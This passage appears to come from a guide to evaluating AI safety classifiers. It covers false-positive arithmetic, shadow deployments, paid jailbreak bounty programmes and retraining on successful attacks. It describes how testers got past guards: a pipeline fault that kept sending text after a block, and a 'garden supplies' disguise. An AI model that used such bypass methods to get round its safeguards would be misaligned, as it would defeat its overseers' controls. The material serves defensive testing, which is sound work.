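HaloGuard's smaller model has an average precision of 91.8% on the benchmarks, where harmful prompts are common. Suppose only 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful in a chatbot's traffic, and the error rates stay the same. A million prompts contain 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones. The guard would catch 905 of the harmful prompts and flag

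0.043 × 999,000 ≈ 43,000

of the harmless ones. Only about 2% of its flags would be right. A chatbot that refused every flagged prompt would turn away roughly 47 innocent users for each guilty one.

The false-positive rate in real use should be much lower than this, because benchmark prompts are harder than ordinary traffic. Many benchmarks include harmless prompts meant to resemble harmful ones, while most real users ask about recipes, homework and code. When Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds, they allowed ten times as many extra false alarms on a benchmark of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts as on ordinary multi-turn conversations. The table shows how precision would change if the guard still caught 90.5% of harmful prompts.

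| False-positive rate | False alarms per million prompts | Flags that are right, if 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful | Flags that are right, if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 43,000 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 15% | 2% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 64% | 15% |

Even a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which would look excellent on a benchmark, means that most flags are wrong. The developer can raise the threshold, but the guard will then miss more harmful prompts.

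Sending flagged prompts to a second classifier is often a better solution. If the second classifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both would flag about 820 harmful prompts and 1,850 harmless ones, so 31% of the final flags would be right. Two classifiers trained on the same generated data usually share some mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely about attacks than two separate classifiers did, and that the pair with the probe caught more attacks. In their final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system refuses 0.05% of traffic, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the probe's flags leads to a refusal.

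### Measuring on live traffic

A developer can measure false alarms before launch with a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores live traffic but its outputs have no effect. Cunningham and colleagues ran one for a month from 1 December 2025, and it produced the 0.05% figure.

That figure is the share of all traffic flagged. Some of the flags may have been correct, so the false-positive rate could be lower. A developer can check this by having people label a sample of the flagged texts. Finding misses is harder. In the example with 1 harmful prompt in 1,000, HaloGuard would miss 95 harmful prompts among about 956,000 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged prompts would contain about one. The developer can make better use of the labels by sampling more heavily from prompts that score just below the threshold and weighting the results as before.

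The paper compares its 0.05% with the rise of 0.38 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues measured in 2025. That comparison overstates how much the new design reduced false alarms. The paper also tested its own version of the old design, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in the public WildChat dataset. That version refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% probably came from changes other than the new design, such as the thresholds. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but cost far more to run.

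The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did when all of them had the same refusal rate on WildChat. Developers of a chatbot used mainly by chemists therefore need to test its classifier on chemists' questions.

### Paying people to break it

A test set contains only attacks that someone has already thought of, and real attackers change their methods once a classifier blocks them. Developers therefore pay people to attack the working system.

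Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by their classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. To succeed, a tester had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten, even when answers needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When answers needed full detail, the best tester got six.

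That is good evidence for the prototype, but it refused about 44% of real traffic, so no company could have used it. The improved version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and did well on automatic tests. It blocked more than 95% of the held-out attacks, compared with 14% for the chatbot's own safety training. But the testers had spent their 3,000 hours looking for weaknesses in the prototype, not in this version.

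The programme also showed that red-team results can mislead. On a sample of the testers' prompts, the system with both classifiers gave a harmful answer to 0.5%, compared with 14% for a chatbot with ordinary safety training and no classifiers. The right baseline is 14% rather than 100%, since even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16%. Many testers had probably changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer dangerous. Testers also found that long or vague answers could score well with the automatic grader without being very useful. The one apparent universal jailbreak was due to the surrounding software, which kept sending text to the user after the classifier had signalled it to stop, a fault that testing the classifier alone would not have revealed.

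Cunningham and colleagues used a similar method on four systems, with eight questions instead of ten. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five questions.

| System | Attack queries | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
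| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single weakness found in testing. If its true rate were the same as that of the second system in the table, testers would find at most one weakness in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. At the first system's rate, they would do so about 12% of the time. The questions and payments also changed during the project. The results suggest that the three newer systems are at least as hard to break as the old design, but they don't establish how those three rank. The two-stage systems also need much less compute to run than the old design, while the single classifier needs 50% more than the old design.

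Testers can miss a universal jailbreak that exists. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Turning discoveries into new seeds

A successful attack is a good seed because the classifier is known to miss it. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a weekly cycle for collecting such attacks. For four days, anyone can submit attacks against an AI agent protected by the guard. Over the next three days, the developers select the successful ones and retrain the guard. A filter removes attacks that are too similar to others, and testers earn more for new ideas. Some attacks try to make the agent reveal secrets such as passwords. The developers plant known secrets in the system and look for exact matches, so a password the agent made up doesn't count as a success. They have not yet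 published figures showing how much the guard improves from one week to the next.

Suppose several testers get past the health forum's classifier by calling injections "garden supplies". The developer could use their posts as follows:

1. Have a person confirm that each post breaks the policy.
2. Put some testers' posts aside for testing, and use the others as seeds. All of one tester's posts go to the same side.
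3. Generate variations with other drugs and other disguises, and write harmless twins about real garden supplies.
4. Retrain the classifier, reset its threshold and test it on the posts put aside in step 2.
5. Run all the earlier tests again, including those for other categories and for false alarms.

Without step 2, the developer couldn't tell whether the classifier had learned to recognise disguises or only memorised the posts. The twins in step 3 check that the classifier isn't flagging every post about gardening, which is the easiest way to catch these adverts. Sharma and colleagues recommend keeping a set of old attacks for step 5, since a new version can be better on average but vulnerable to an attack that the previous one blocked.
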